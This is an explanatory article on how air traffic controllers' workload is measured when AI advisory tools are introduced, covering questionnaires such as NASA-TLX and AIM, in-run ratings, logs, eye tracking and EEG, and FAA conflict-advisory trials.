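# Air traffic controllers' workload when AI advice is introduced: how it is measured, whether early distraction fades, and when a tool is ready for operational use

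## What does an air traffic controller do, and where does an AI adviser fit in?

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart and keep them moving. Away from airports, two aircraft are in conflict when their paths will bring them too close together, usually within five nautical miles, according to *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research news service. Controllers in large control centers use radar and radio to prevent these conflicts. Each works a sector, a block of airspace that one person or a small team can handle. The Transportation Research Board, part of the US National Academies, counted more than 750 sectors over the continental United States in 2010 and reported that aircraft typically spend under 15 minutes in each.

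Software has supported controllers' work for decades. Newer AI advisory tools use machine learning or similar methods to offer information or a recommendation, which a person may accept or reject. Such a tool may reduce a controller's effort, or it may distract them from the aircraft at the wrong moment. Several people work on the same flight, and the effect depends a good deal on which of them reads the advice.

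### One flight through one sector

*Executive and Planner Controller*, from the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, gives the example of flight IVB995, which is heading for a sector at 32,000 feet and whose crew would like to cruise at 40,000. The planner controller deals with the flight before its crew makes any call. Another aircraft, already level at 40,000 feet, will leave the sector over the same point, so the planner sets IVB995's exit height at 38,000. A third aircraft will cross at 36,000, so the planner advises stopping IVB995's initial climb at 34,000.

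Some minutes later the crew comes on the radio, and the tactical controller talks to them from then on. He or she clears the climb to 34,000 feet, sees that the aircraft is climbing fast, and asks the planner whether it can go on to 38,000. They agree that it can. The tactical controller then wants a more direct route so that the crew gets its height sooner. The planner telephones the next sector for approval, and IVB995 reaches 40,000 feet after all. Nothing unusual happened, yet the two controllers consulted each other three times about one aircraft, and any advice from software arrives during this kind of exchange.

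The tactical controller looks a few minutes ahead. SKYbrary's *The Area Controller* describes a continuous scan in which the controller spends a second or two on each aircraft, leaves none unchecked for more than about a minute, and is interrupted by radio and telephone calls. The planner works further ahead, on aircraft that have not yet arrived.

In practice, the planner and the controller on the radio don't divide their work strictly. *Section 10. Team Position Responsibilities*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules for controllers, recognizes "no absolute divisions of responsibilities" within a sector team and gives both positions the duty to ensure separation. One person may also do both jobs when traffic is light, so the person on the radio may have a tool meant for the planner.

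The traffic manager never speaks to IVB995. The mission of traffic management is to balance demand with capacity, according to the FAA's *Section 1. General*. Staff at the agency's national Command Center set the flow for the entire day, according to State Aviation Journal's *ATC System Command Center Balances Demand with Capacity*. If too many flights are due in one sector at six o'clock, a traffic manager can delay some or reroute them. These measures never take priority over separation. A poor decision by the traffic manager causes delays or leaves a tactical controller with an overfull sector.

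### Task load, workload and attention

Analysts can measure task load, the demands that traffic and equipment place on a controller as measured from outside, by adding up the time the tactical controller spends on each flight. The Transportation Research Board's *Traffic Controller Staffing in the En Route Domain* (2010) reviewed a model of this kind built by MITRE, a research corporation that works for the FAA. The model allots 17.4 seconds to accepting an aircraft into the sector, 14.6 to clearing a climb or descent, 27.6 to resolving a possible conflict and 14.0 to handing the aircraft on. A flight that needs all four takes about 74 seconds. Eight such flights in 15 minutes take about 590 seconds, and under an early rule a sector needed a second controller once the total passed 600. A flight that only cruises through takes roughly half as much time, so the number of aircraft alone is a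 poor guide to how busy a sector is.

These times are less precise than their decimals suggest. MITRE built most of them from estimates for single actions, such as keystrokes and spoken words, and the Transportation Research Board noted that MITRE's simulations apparently timed the physical actions but left out some of the perceiving and thinking. The 27.6 seconds for a conflict include 1.3 seconds for deciding on the first turn. The missing thinking time is a problem for assessing advisory tools, because reading a suggestion and deciding whether to trust it is nearly all thinking.

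Workload is the effort a particular controller makes to meet those demands at a particular time. Researchers estimate it from ratings, behavior or bodily signals. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) explains that workload does not simply follow task load, because it also depends on the controller's skill and strategy. Sperandio showed in 1971 that controllers meet an unexpected rise in traffic by spending less time on each aircraft. They may also drop minor tasks, widen the spacing between aircraft or ask a colleague to take over some of the work. A new tool could therefore add to the demands on a controller without making the job feel much harder, because the controller has cut back on something else.

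A controller must maintain situation awareness, which means understanding where aircraft are, what they are doing and what will happen next. SKYbrary's *ATC Task Demand* breaks the task into perceiving, comprehending and anticipating the flight paths of many aircraft while new ones keep arriving. Situation awareness let the tactical controller see that IVB995 could safely climb further. But it is easily disrupted. The National Research Council cites a finding that controllers who spend more than half their time talking to pilots report a disturbed picture of the traffic.

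A tool distracts controllers when it draws their attention away from the separation task while the task needs it. A small, clear example comes from simulations by AISA, an EU-funded project whose prototype gave controllers information through recorded spoken messages. CORDIS reports that controllers generally disliked this because they expect only pilots to talk to them, and that some found the messages came too early. Both complaints were about how and when the information was delivered, so even correct information can distract.

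Less work is not always better. According to SKYbrary's *Controller Workload*, a controller who has too little work for too long is more likely to lose track of the primary task. In a 1990 Canadian analysis of 217 incidents, summarized by the National Research Council, most operational errors happened in low-complexity traffic. These counts show that overload doesn't explain every error, but they can't show that a quiet hour is riskier than a busy one, because controllers may spend more of their hours in light traffic.

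Watching for rare events is hard work. In laboratory studies, people report considerable mental effort even when the task looks simple, and most of the decline in their ability to detect these events comes within the first 30 minutes. A tool that takes over routine work and leaves the controller to watch for its mistakes may therefore cut task load a good deal but barely reduce workload.

### What the tools offer, and to whom

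Conflict warnings are the kind of advice controllers have used longest, and they are the nearest precedent for AI, although these systems mostly use ordinary calculation without machine learning. Short-term conflict alert uses radar tracks to warn the tactical controller up to two minutes ahead. The controller must then assess the situation immediately, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the partnership that modernizes Europe's air traffic system. Medium-term conflict detection looks up to 20 minutes ahead, according to SKYbrary's *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)* (2025). AIN's *Eurocontrol upbeat over conflict-resolution tool* (2007) describes a version that sends the warning to the planner, who can look at it, wait and look again.

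Some tools suggest how to resolve a conflict as well as warning of it. SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* lists one that a tactical controller normally switches on to check a pair of aircraft, and that may propose a new heading for one or both. It also lists a "what-if" probe, which lets the controller test a clearance before issuing it. Both tools respond to a controller's request. Project Bluebird, run by the British air traffic provider NATS with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is studying how AI could do more. A University of Warwick researcher on the project, writing in Stuff, describes agents that would monitor a sector continuously and recommend clearances for the tactical controller to judge. The controller would have between seconds and a few minutes to do this, depending on traffic, and would spend part of that time working out why the suggestion is a good one,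 which one controller told the researcher was "the bit we don't know".

Arrival sequences pass from traffic managers to the tactical controller's screen. When American centers meter arrivals, controllers must display the scheduled times and meet them to within a minute. They have much of the aircraft's time in the sector to do this, but they are less free to ignore the output than they are with other tools, because a controller who cannot comply has to coordinate with the supervisor, traffic management and neighboring sectors. The FAA also cautions that the times can become less accurate, for example when traffic managers reorder the flights. The controller may have to make a new plan after each change.

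Speech recognition transcribes what a controller says but gives no advice about the traffic. Under FAA rules, a controller must make sure that a computer entry accompanies each clearance, and software can create that entry from the spoken words. The tactical controller, or a planner who is helping, then has a few seconds to check it before the next call. Medium-term conflict detection uses the clearances that controllers enter, as FlightGlobal describes, so an uncaught error in a recorded height could produce a false warning or hide a real conflict.

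Camera-based aids are designed for airport tower controllers. Aimee, from the NATS-owned company Searidge Technologies, analyzes video of the whole airfield and flags a possible conflict so that the controller looks there. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* reports tests at Heathrow and at Singapore's Changi airport. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) reviews several systems, including APSARA, which is for controllers who run an airfield remotely from screens. APSARA marks raised risks, such as an aircraft straying onto a runway, on the monitoring display itself. If another aircraft is about to land, the controller may have only seconds to read the warning and respond.

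Traffic managers have the most time to consider advice. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) describes the FAA's SMART, a flow-planning tool that helps them anticipate congestion and bad weather. Such tools support decisions that can be hours away, and managers can discuss a recommendation with colleagues before acting on it.

Some research systems do more than advise. CODA, an en route assistant that Causse and colleagues also cover, sets its level of automation based on the traffic and on data from sensors on the controller's body. At the highest level, it takes over whole tasks. The controller then supervises, and results from this setup do not transfer easily to a controller who is weighing one suggestion at a time.

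### From the simulator to the control room

Developers can test the same tool in simulations or on live data. In a real-time simulation, controllers work artificial or recorded traffic, and experimenters can run the same hour of traffic with and without the tool. In a fast-time simulation, software models the controllers as well as the traffic. In shadow mode, as CORDIS defines it for an EU demonstration project, the tool runs on live radar and flight data without directly affecting the traffic. Kelly reports that in a shadow-mode trial at Malmö in Sweden, a tactical and a planner controller sat at separate positions and shadowed the team working the sector, while someone at another position kept the flight data up to date.

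In shadow mode, the shadow team works with real, untidy traffic, but its clearances are not sent to the aircraft. The aircraft therefore never respond to them, and nobody's safety depends on what the team overlooks. In a limited live trial, mistakes can affect safety, but use of the tool is restricted, perhaps to a few sectors or quiet hours. In full operation, controllers use the tool routinely.

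Published accounts do not clearly distinguish these stages. Kelly describes the Malmö test as shadow mode, while FlightGlobal, in an account of two years of field testing, lists Malmö with Maastricht and Rome under "live trials". The two reports may cover different tests. Still, "live" can mean only that a trial used live data, so it is worth checking whether the trial also affected real flights.

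Early operational use, the first weeks or months in which advice can affect real traffic, should be considered separately from later use. Controllers have not yet made the tool part of their regular scan, so they have to interrupt something else to look at it. Engineers are also still adjusting the tool, so what controllers see in the second week may differ from what they see in the twentieth. The SESAR Joint Undertaking notes that even short-term conflict alert needs specific tuning to limit false alerts and still warn in time. Controllers can also still work the old way, and a cautious one can do the job twice, once alone and once with the tool, which is more work than either method. One controller's recollection of a simpler tool, conflict alerts, gives limited evidence that this early unease can pass quickly. The controller told the researcher in Stuff that "we were all quite nervous"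 when the alerts arrived, but that confidence came soon, along with a sense of when the alerts were wrong.

A claim that a tool reduces workload should therefore specify what "less work" means, whose work it refers to, and when it was measured. "Less" can mean less per aircraft or less per hour. Controllers' workload limits how much traffic the airspace can take, and CORDIS describes the purpose of automation partly as freeing controllers to handle more aircraft, which would use up some of the saving. It also matters whose workload is measured, because the saving may not stay with the controller the tool helps. The usual team has one planner for each tactical controller, but better planning tools have led SESAR Joint Undertaking to propose one planner for two tactical controllers, each in a different sector. That planner may be no less busy than before. Timing matters too, since measurements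 from the third week and the third year could differ and both be correct.

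## How is a controller's workload measured?

Researchers cannot measure workload directly, so they estimate it from controllers' reports, actions and physical responses, and from the traffic itself. An advisory tool complicates all four measures because it changes how controllers work as well as how hard they work. For example, a tactical controller who sends clearances by text will spend less time on the radio, whether or not the job has become easier.

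### Ratings after a run

The most common way to measure controllers' workload is to ask them to rate it. Hart and Staveland, the NASA researchers who developed the best-known workload questionnaire in the 1980s, noted that subjective ratings are also the standard for checking other measures. So when a brain signal and a rating disagree, researchers have no better third measure to determine which is right.

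The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. The controller marks each one from 0 to 100 in steps of five. A higher mark means more load, so a high mark for performance means the controller thinks the run went badly.

The original scoring adds a second step. NASA separates the magnitude of each load, which is the rating, from its importance as a source of load, which is the weight. To find the weights, the controller looks at the scales two at a time and picks the one that contributed more to the workload. Six scales make 15 pairs, and a scale's weight is the number of times the controller picked it, from 0 to 5. The analyst multiplies each rating by its weight, adds the six products and divides by 15:

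score = sum of (weight × rating) / 15

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | 295 | 15 | 975 |

The weighted score is 975 / 15 = 65.0. The plain average of the six ratings is lower, at 295 / 6 = 49.2, because it counts the low physical demand as heavily as the high mental demand. Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthetic TLX* that most researchers now skip the weights, which take time to collect and have no clear benefit. Readers therefore need to know which method a trial used before comparing its scores with another trial's.

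The scales often rise and fall together, so the choice between the weighted score and the plain average may matter little when traffic gets heavier. But a tool can lower some ratings while raising others. Suppose that in the example above a tool cuts time pressure from 70 to 50 but raises mental demand from 80 to 90 and frustration from 40 to 60. With the same weights, the weighted score falls from 65.0 to 64.3, while the plain average rises from 49.2 to 50.8. Both changes are small, but an evaluator who published only one of them could report either a decrease or an increase in workload. The six separate ratings are more informative because they show that the controller felt less hurried but thought harder and was more frustrated.

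Controllers usually fill in the questionnaire at the end of a simulation exercise of 60 to 90 minutes, according to SKYbrary's *NASA Task Load Index (NASA TLX)*. A controller who struggled with a burst of advisories for three minutes therefore has to account for it in a single set of ratings covering the whole exercise. Kuo and colleagues point out that there is no universal threshold for overload, so a score of 65 is most informative when it can be compared with the same person's score from a run without the tool.

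A single total also can't show which part of the job has become harder. EUROCONTROL, the European organization for the safety of air navigation, wanted a questionnaire that could, because automation tends to replace physical activity with thinking and watching. Its SHAPE project, which studied how controllers and automation work together, produced AIM (Assessment of the Impact on Mental workload). *A Tool for the Assessment of the Impact of Change* (Low, 2004) describes the questionnaire.

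In the full version of AIM, controllers rate 46 items of air traffic control work after a run. They rate each item twice on a seven-point scale, once for the mental effort it took and once for its difficulty. Analysts then average the ratings within nine groups, which include multitasking (seven items), memory, planning, decision-making and team awareness. They keep effort and difficulty separate because each may call for a different change to the design. A nine-item version gives a quick overview, and short tests of four to eleven items each cover a single group.

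Controllers can rate their workload in a run by itself or relative to the current system. Low recommends the relative version when the trial doesn't include the current system but the controllers know it well. If the trial doesn't include it and the controllers don't know it, Low advises against using AIM.

AIM's detail is an advantage when assessing an AI tool. If a conflict adviser made planning easier but left the controller with more to remember, the planning and memory scores could show both effects. The scores are still rough, since a 6 for effort means more effort than a 3 but not necessarily twice as much. Controllers fill in AIM at the end, so it can't show when the extra effort occurred. According to SKYbrary, the SHAPE questionnaires are suitable for operational trials as well as simulations, so AIM is one of the few measures in this section that could easily still be used when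 a tool enters early operational use.

### Ratings during a run

To catch short peaks in workload, researchers ask for ratings while the controller is working. A British air traffic control evaluation unit at Bournemouth developed the Instantaneous Self-Assessment, or ISA. A light flashes at the controller's position, usually every two minutes, and the controller presses one of five buttons. The light goes out after 20 seconds if the controller hasn't answered. On the scale in SKYbrary's *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)*, 1 means there is nothing to do, 3 means a busy pace that the controller could keep up continuously, and 5 means the controller is falling behind and losing the full picture.

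The FAA's equivalent is the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique, or ATWIT, in which controllers press a numbered key when prompted. It goes back to Stein's *Air Traffic Controller Workload* (1985), which studied ten controllers in a series of one-hour simulations. A more recent FAA keypad has a ten-point scale. For *Optimization of Air Traffic Control Information Presentation* (2021), Zingale, Woroch and colleagues told controllers to press 1 or 2 when they could do everything easily, and 9 or 10 when they were leaving essential tasks unfinished and had difficulty separating aircraft.

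People can report even brief peaks in workload. Verwey and Veltman (1996), in *Detecting Short Periods of Elevated Workload*, gave 12 drivers an extra visual or mental task for 10, 30 or 60 seconds and compared nine ways of measuring the effect. Both ratings and performance on a secondary task detected the 10-second periods. But the experimenters decided when those periods occurred. In a control room, nobody knows in advance when an advisory will cause trouble, and a request for a rating every two minutes may arrive well after a ten-second struggle.

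Missing answers cause a worse problem, because controllers don't miss prompts at random. They answer late when they are busy, and under heavy pressure they ignore ISA completely. Suppose a controller gives an average rating of 2.5 on 17 prompts and misses three more at the peak, when each rating would have been a 5. The recorded average is 2.5 instead of about 2.9 and, more seriously, the ratings contain no record of the overload. Analysts should report missed prompts and slow answers alongside the ratings. SKYbrary also recommends looking at the highest rating before the average, because simulated traffic builds up and tails off, and the quiet periods lower the average.

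### Does answering disturb the work?

*An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload* (Tattersall and Foord, 1996) tested whether giving ISA ratings interferes with the task being rated. Participants used a joystick to follow a square moving across a display, and the task became harder when the square sped up. The ISA ratings correlated with ratings at the end of the task, heart rate variability and tracking accuracy, so ISA worked reasonably well as a measure. But participants tracked the square less accurately during the periods when they had to give ratings, regardless of whether they spoke the rating or pressed a key.

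Studies closer to air traffic control have found milder effects. SKYbrary describes a 1995 EUROCONTROL experiment in which answering by keyboard slightly worsened performance and answering aloud did not, and a 1994 study by Jordan that found no intrusion. The tasks may explain the difference. Tracking a moving square takes constant attention, so any interruption worsens performance somewhat, whereas a controller can often finish a clearance before answering. Zingale and colleagues asked their controllers how much the keypad had interfered with their work. The median answer was 3.5 out of 10, but answers ranged from 1 to 10.

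Workload prompts may disturb controllers more when the AI tool is on, because controllers have to handle both prompts and advisories in the spare moments between radio calls. If so, the disturbance would not cancel out when the same controllers answer the same prompts with and without the tool. Experimenters could check this by running a few sessions without prompts.

During live traffic, the disturbance from rating prompts could affect real aircraft. SKYbrary recommends ISA for field trials only if a person triggers the prompts and takes responsibility for avoiding distraction. Airbus used a similar arrangement on prototype airliners, where an observer triggered the pilots' rating keypad when their tasks changed or about every three minutes. In a control room, however, an observer who waits for a quiet moment will miss the periods of highest workload.

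### What controllers do

Computer and radio logs can show, without interrupting controllers, how long they talk, how many entries they make and how quickly they respond. Some of these measures change predictably with traffic. In one of the two sectors that Zingale and colleagues simulated, tactical controllers accepted incoming aircraft an average of 121 seconds before the sector boundary in moderate traffic and 100 seconds in busy traffic. They also handed off aircraft leaving the sector sooner in busy traffic. The researchers took both changes as signs that the controllers were regulating their own workload.

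Logs are harder to interpret when a tool changes how controllers work. Half the aircraft in that trial could receive clearances as text, so controllers may have talked less only because they typed more. An AI tool that drafts clearances would reduce typing but add reading, and the log would record only the change in typing. Response delay is ambiguous too. A controller who takes 15 seconds to answer an advisory may have been thinking about it, dealing with another aircraft or unaware of it.

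Counting clicks on the tool has similar weaknesses. Zingale and colleagues logged about 86,000 interactions of all kinds, of which 4,808, or about 6 percent, involved new tools other than text messaging. But as the researchers acknowledge, a controller could read a conflict warning and act on it without clicking anything, so the log missed some use of the tools. It also included mistaken clicks. Two trackball buttons opened different menus from the same spot on an aircraft's label, and the recordings showed controllers opening the wrong one.

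A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. The controller does the main job while also responding to something simple, such as a tone, and slower responses suggest less spare attention. Kuo and colleagues caution that the extra task can itself increase the workload of the main one. The delay in answering an ISA prompt provides much the same information without another task, but the prompt can also disturb the controller's work.

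Performance on the main task is the least sensitive measure of workload, because people can work much harder and still get everything right. After excluding cases they couldn't attribute to the controllers, Zingale and colleagues found only four losses of separation in the whole simulation. All four happened to controllers working alone, three of them in busy traffic, but four cases are too few for statistical analysis. A trial without any losses would provide very little information about workload.

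### Estimates from the traffic

Some estimates don't require any data from the controller. Dynamic density, which Laudeman and colleagues described in 1998, combines several features of the traffic into one number. An analyst might count the aircraft in the sector, those changing height, speed or heading, and the pairs that are close together, then multiply each count by a weight and add the results:

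dynamic density = (w₁ × x₁) + (w₂ × x₂) + ... + (wₙ × xₙ)

Here each x is a traffic feature and each w is its weight. Researchers can choose the weights that make the score best match controllers' workload ratings. Two sectors with 12 aircraft each can have very different scores.

Other researchers have estimated workload from the number and type of clearances, or with neural networks and other machine-learning models trained on traffic data. *Multimodal Deep Learning for ATCO Command Lifecycle Modeling and Workload Prediction* (Tan, 2025) reviews this work and adds a model meant to reconstruct the controller's spoken commands from the movements of aircraft near an airport. For each maneuver, the model estimates how long beforehand the controller gave the command and how long the command lasted. Adding up the estimated speaking times would give a rough picture of how busy the controller was.

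So far the estimates are very rough. Tan reports an overall R² of 0.19, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The estimated delay between command and maneuver was wrong by almost nine seconds on average. That error is longer than many commands take to say, and it makes the estimate too coarse to show whether the controller had time to read an advisory.

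None of these estimates includes the tool, and better predictions wouldn't change that. Two runs with identical traffic have the same dynamic density, even if the controller spends one of them reading suggestions. Similarly, a model trained on data from before the tool was introduced reflects how people worked without it. Traffic-based estimates measure only the part of task load that comes from aircraft. They are still useful as a check, because they can show that the runs with the tool happened to have easier traffic, or that following the tool's advice made the traffic simpler.

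Kuo and colleagues had AI agents carry out a task and forecast the NASA-TLX ratings a person would give. They compared the forecasts with ratings from 162 people who drafted emails, shopped on a website or talked with an AI agent. The forecasts were closest when the agent simulated the task, but people and agents were sensitive to different sources of workload. The experiment did not test air traffic control tasks, so it gives no grounds yet for replacing controllers' ratings with simulated ones.

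### Eyes, brain and heart

Bodily signals can indicate workload without relying on anyone's opinion or requiring the controller to answer questions. Pupils widen with mental effort, and the cameras that measure them can also record where a person looks and for how long. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, tends to fall as effort rises. Developers want to use these signals during work as well as in trials, as with the CODA assistant, described in SESAR 3 JU's *Operational services and environment description (OSED)* (2024).

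All of these signals also change for reasons other than workload. Pupils shrink in bright light, so a tool that opens a bright window could make them smaller even as workload goes up. Controllers talk a lot, and talking changes their breathing, which affects heart rate variability. EEG electrodes also pick up electrical activity from the muscles that move the eyes and produce speech. Kuo and colleagues find no consensus on which signals are most reliable.

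### An FAA trial with ratings, eye tracking and EEG

Zingale and colleagues recorded ratings, eye movements and EEG in the same simulation, so their results show how far the measures agree. The 16 participants were current en route controllers, half with five or fewer years of experience and half with 15 or more. They spent a week learning the simulator and its new tools, then a week on the tests. The tools included a conflict probe, suggested reroutes, speed advisories and text messaging to pilots.

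Each controller worked the tactical position in simulations of New York sectors 10 and 27, sometimes alone and sometimes with a second controller as planner. Moderate traffic was close to the number of aircraft at which the FAA's monitoring system raises an alert, and busy traffic was about 130 percent of that number. Each run lasted 40 minutes, and controllers were asked to rate their workload every two minutes. The trial shows how the measures respond to traffic and staffing, but because the tools were available throughout, it can't show how much work they added or saved.

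| Measure | Moderate traffic | Busy traffic | Alone | With a planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating, sector 10 (1 to 10) | 2.65 | 4.01 | 3.83 | 2.83 |
| Workload rating, sector 27 (1 to 10) | 2.57 | 4.52 | 4.06 | 3.03 |
| Pupil diameter, sector 10 (mm) | 4.85 | 4.95 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Pupil diameter, sector 27 (mm) | 4.83 | 5.45 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

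Both the ratings and pupil size indicated that busy traffic was harder, but only the ratings showed that a planner helped. The logs partly support the ratings, since tactical controllers in sector 27 accepted aircraft about 11 seconds earlier when they had a planner. Pupil size may not be sensitive enough to detect a planner's effect. Sharing the job may also have made it feel more manageable while the controller's concentration stayed about the same.

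Pupil size didn't help in judging the display either. Each new tool added symbols to the aircraft's labels. The researchers found no relationship between controllers' pupil size and how crowded a label they were looking at, although they had expected pupils to widen at more crowded labels. A controller looking at a simple label may be working out a complicated problem involving several other aircraft, so the effort at that moment doesn't necessarily have much to do with the label.

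The EEG results were weaker still. The researchers examined activity in four brain regions around the moment when a controller looked at a label. They divided each half-second recording into ten windows and tested each window for effects of experience, traffic and staffing, separately for the two sectors. If there were no real effects, about 12 of these 240 tests of main effects would still come out positive by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold. The researchers found six positive results and concede that they may be noise, as the low count suggests.

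One group of four pressed "1" at 97 percent of the rating prompts. The researchers dropped that group, which left ratings from 12 people. The four were probably pressing a button to dismiss the prompt, though they may have found even the busy traffic effortless. In a trial of a new tool, ratings like theirs could hide an increase in workload.

Even two simple counts of traffic rose by different amounts between moderate and busy runs. The average number of aircraft in sector 10 at one time rose by only 9 percent, from 10.7 to 11.7, while calls from pilots rose by 40 percent, from 89 to 125 per run.

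Some disagreement between the measures is inevitable because they cover different lengths of time and different parts of the process. The EEG analysis covered half a second, the keypad rating the moment of the prompt, and the questionnaire the whole run. Traffic counts describe the demands on the controller, logs show how the controller dealt with them, and ratings show how the work felt. A tactical controller may accept aircraft later to make time to use a tool, yet still report a comfortable workload rating of 3. Comparing the measures might reveal this change, which averaging them would hide.

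### What a new AI tool calls for

None of these measures shows how much attention the tool itself takes. A trial of an AI adviser should keep the ratings and logs, but it should also measure at least how long controllers look at the tool, how long they take to judge each advisory, and how well they know the traffic while using it.

An eye tracker can measure how long a controller looks at the tool. Distraction depends more on when controllers look and what they neglect meanwhile than on the total time, because they have to look at even a useful tool. Four minutes an hour in short glances may do less harm than a single 40-second look while two aircraft are converging. Evaluators can compare the longest gap between looks at each aircraft with and without the tool. Zingale and colleagues had cameras that could locate a controller's gaze on the displays, but they mainly analyzed pupil size and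 clicks and did not report how long controllers looked at each tool.

To measure how long a controller takes to judge an advisory, evaluators need to record when it appeared, when the controller first looked at it and when he or she accepted or rejected it. The wait before the first look reflects how busy the controller was, or how easy the advisory was to overlook. The time between the first look and the decision, minus any interruptions, is mostly spent judging. If a tool gives 30 advisories an hour and each takes eight seconds to judge, the controller spends four minutes of every hour on them. In MITRE's task-time model, that is almost enough time to resolve nine conflicts.

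Measuring only how long controllers look at the tool's window would understate the work of checking its advice, because checking a suggested heading also means looking at the surrounding aircraft. Rejecting advice takes time too. In the FAA trial, 70 percent of the controllers' interactions with the arrival-timing tool were rejections of its speed or route advisories. Controllers could also let an advisory time out. The log can't show whether a controller never noticed the advisory or studied it and decided to ignore it, but an eye tracker often can.

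Asking controllers to rate their own situation awareness isn't enough. Controllers in the FAA trial rated theirs after each run, and the ratings did not differ significantly with traffic, staffing or experience. Yet one controller said afterwards that he had lost situation awareness while working alone in busy traffic. Another had not responded to an electronic handoff request before one of the losses of separation, and was surprised to learn that the aircraft was his responsibility.

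Probes test situation awareness with questions that have right answers, such as which two aircraft will pass closest to each other. Researchers can freeze the simulation and blank the screen before asking, which tests what the controller remembers but breaks up the work. They can also ask while the traffic is moving and time the answer, but this adds another interruption. Either way, some questions should be about aircraft that the tool's advice has not covered, because the controller will know least about those aircraft if the tool is drawing attention away from the rest of the traffic.

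Evaluators need these data from everyone whose work the tool changes. In the FAA trial, only the tactical controllers wore EEG caps and had their eyes tracked, although planners, when present, made more than 42 percent of the text-messaging entries. Tactical controllers reported a lower workload, but this may be partly because some of their work had shifted to the planners. For a traffic manager, evaluators could instead record how long the manager takes to assess each recommendation and how many telephone calls it leads to.

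## How can a tool meant to save work add to it?

Before an advisory can save any work, the controller has to notice it, read it, compare it with the traffic and decide whether to follow it. If the controller would have solved the problem quickly, these steps can take longer than solving it unaided.

Some of the most useful timings come from the Conflict Resolution Advisory, a tool the FAA was developing in the early 1990s. It added one suggested maneuver to the conflict alert on a tactical controller's screen. The software was rule-based, but the controller still had to judge a suggestion while working the traffic, much as they would with an AI adviser.

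### Noticing and reading an advisory

Cardosi, Warner and colleagues (1992), in *Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory Prototype*, tested an early version with six controllers from the Fort Worth center. In the first week, three of them were free to ignore the advice. Over about 300 alerts, they issued the suggested maneuver 16 times. Mostly they solved the conflict themselves and looked at the message afterwards if they had time. The researchers got too few timings this way, so in the second week they told the other three controllers to read each message aloud and say whether the maneuver was acceptable. When these controllers accepted a maneuver, they said so an average of 12.7 seconds after the message appeared.

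*Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory* (Cardosi, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, 1992) describes a second simulation, which used improved software and eight controllers. This time the controllers took an average of 17.7 seconds to answer a suggestion, and the longest delay was 71 seconds. A suggestion normally stayed on the screen for 24 seconds, but a tenth of the answers took 27 seconds or more. There were about 20 alerts an hour, roughly twice as many as in the first test, and the researchers suspect that the controllers read the messages only when they had time.

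Both averages include the wait before the controller first looked at the message, so they overstate the effort of judging an advisory, perhaps by a lot.

Slow reading also limits the advice the software can give. Aircraft keep moving while the controller reads, so the software has to allow for the delay when it calculates a maneuver. After the first test, engineers raised that allowance from 24 to 40 seconds, which ruled out some solutions. Partly for this reason, the share of alerts for which controllers found no suggestion rose from 11 percent to 28 percent.

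### Checking it against one's own plan

Controllers had good reason to check the suggestions. The prototype had no information about storms or restricted airspace, so it could suggest turning an aircraft toward either. In the second simulation, controllers rejected 65 of the 258 suggestions they judged, usually because the turn was too small or would cause a conflict with a neighboring aircraft. To spot these problems, a controller has to work through the suggested maneuver almost as carefully as one of their own.

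Disagreement causes a further problem when the controller already has a plan. Some of the Fort Worth controllers worried that a different suggestion from the software would undermine their confidence in their own solution. The controller must then compare two plans in the time available for one. Later experiments on conformance, covered in the next section, tested whether advice that matches the controller's own style avoids this.

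Controllers' styles differ. *How do Air Traffic Controllers Use Automation and Tools Differently* (Kraut, Mercer and colleagues) compared two retired controllers who worked the same simulated arrivals to Atlanta with the same tools. One preferred to draw a complete new route and read its waypoints to the pilot. The other sometimes just turned an aircraft off course and later turned it back. The first averaged 431 logged actions per run and the second 341. Two people are too few to show which method is better, but advice in the form of a full route would presumably take the second controller longer to use.

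An explanation can shorten the time a controller spends checking advice. A controller who knows that the software suggested a left turn because of one particular aircraft can look straight at that aircraft, and over time may learn which kinds of advice to doubt. But reading the explanation also takes time. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 20-word explanation takes five seconds. With 24 advisories an hour, that adds up to two minutes of reading, so the explanations save time only if they cut checking by more than two minutes an hour.

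Controllers raised this problem in design workshops for CODA, the adaptive assistant mentioned earlier. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) quotes one comment: "You don't want to lose time by checking." The designers settled on a short automatic notice of what had changed and why, with more detail for controllers who ask for it. They had also given controllers five seconds to veto a task before the assistant took it over. The controllers called this much too short, even for routine tasks such as changing a transponder code, and suggested 10 or 15 seconds. The workshops collected opinions from eight experienced controllers and did not measure whether the shorter explanations save time.

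### Interruption

An advisory that interrupts another task also adds the time needed to resume that task, which psychologists call the resumption lag. In a laboratory experiment by Trafton, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, people took 3.8 seconds to restart after an interruption, compared with 1.9 seconds between uninterrupted actions. Cues visible just before the interruption helped them restart. In another experiment, *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, the delay ranged from 485 to 639 milliseconds depending on which step the interruption came before, but the length of the interruption made no significant difference.

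These effects are small, but they can matter more in air traffic control because aircraft keep moving during an interruption, while a laboratory task is usually paused. *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* draws this distinction and gives air traffic control as an example of work that changes during an interruption. A jet flying at 480 knots covers 2.7 nautical miles in 20 seconds, more than half the usual minimum separation. After reading an advisory, a controller therefore can't just carry on from the same point. According to *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers*, the controller must first find the most urgent conflict, which may not be the one they were working on before the advisory.

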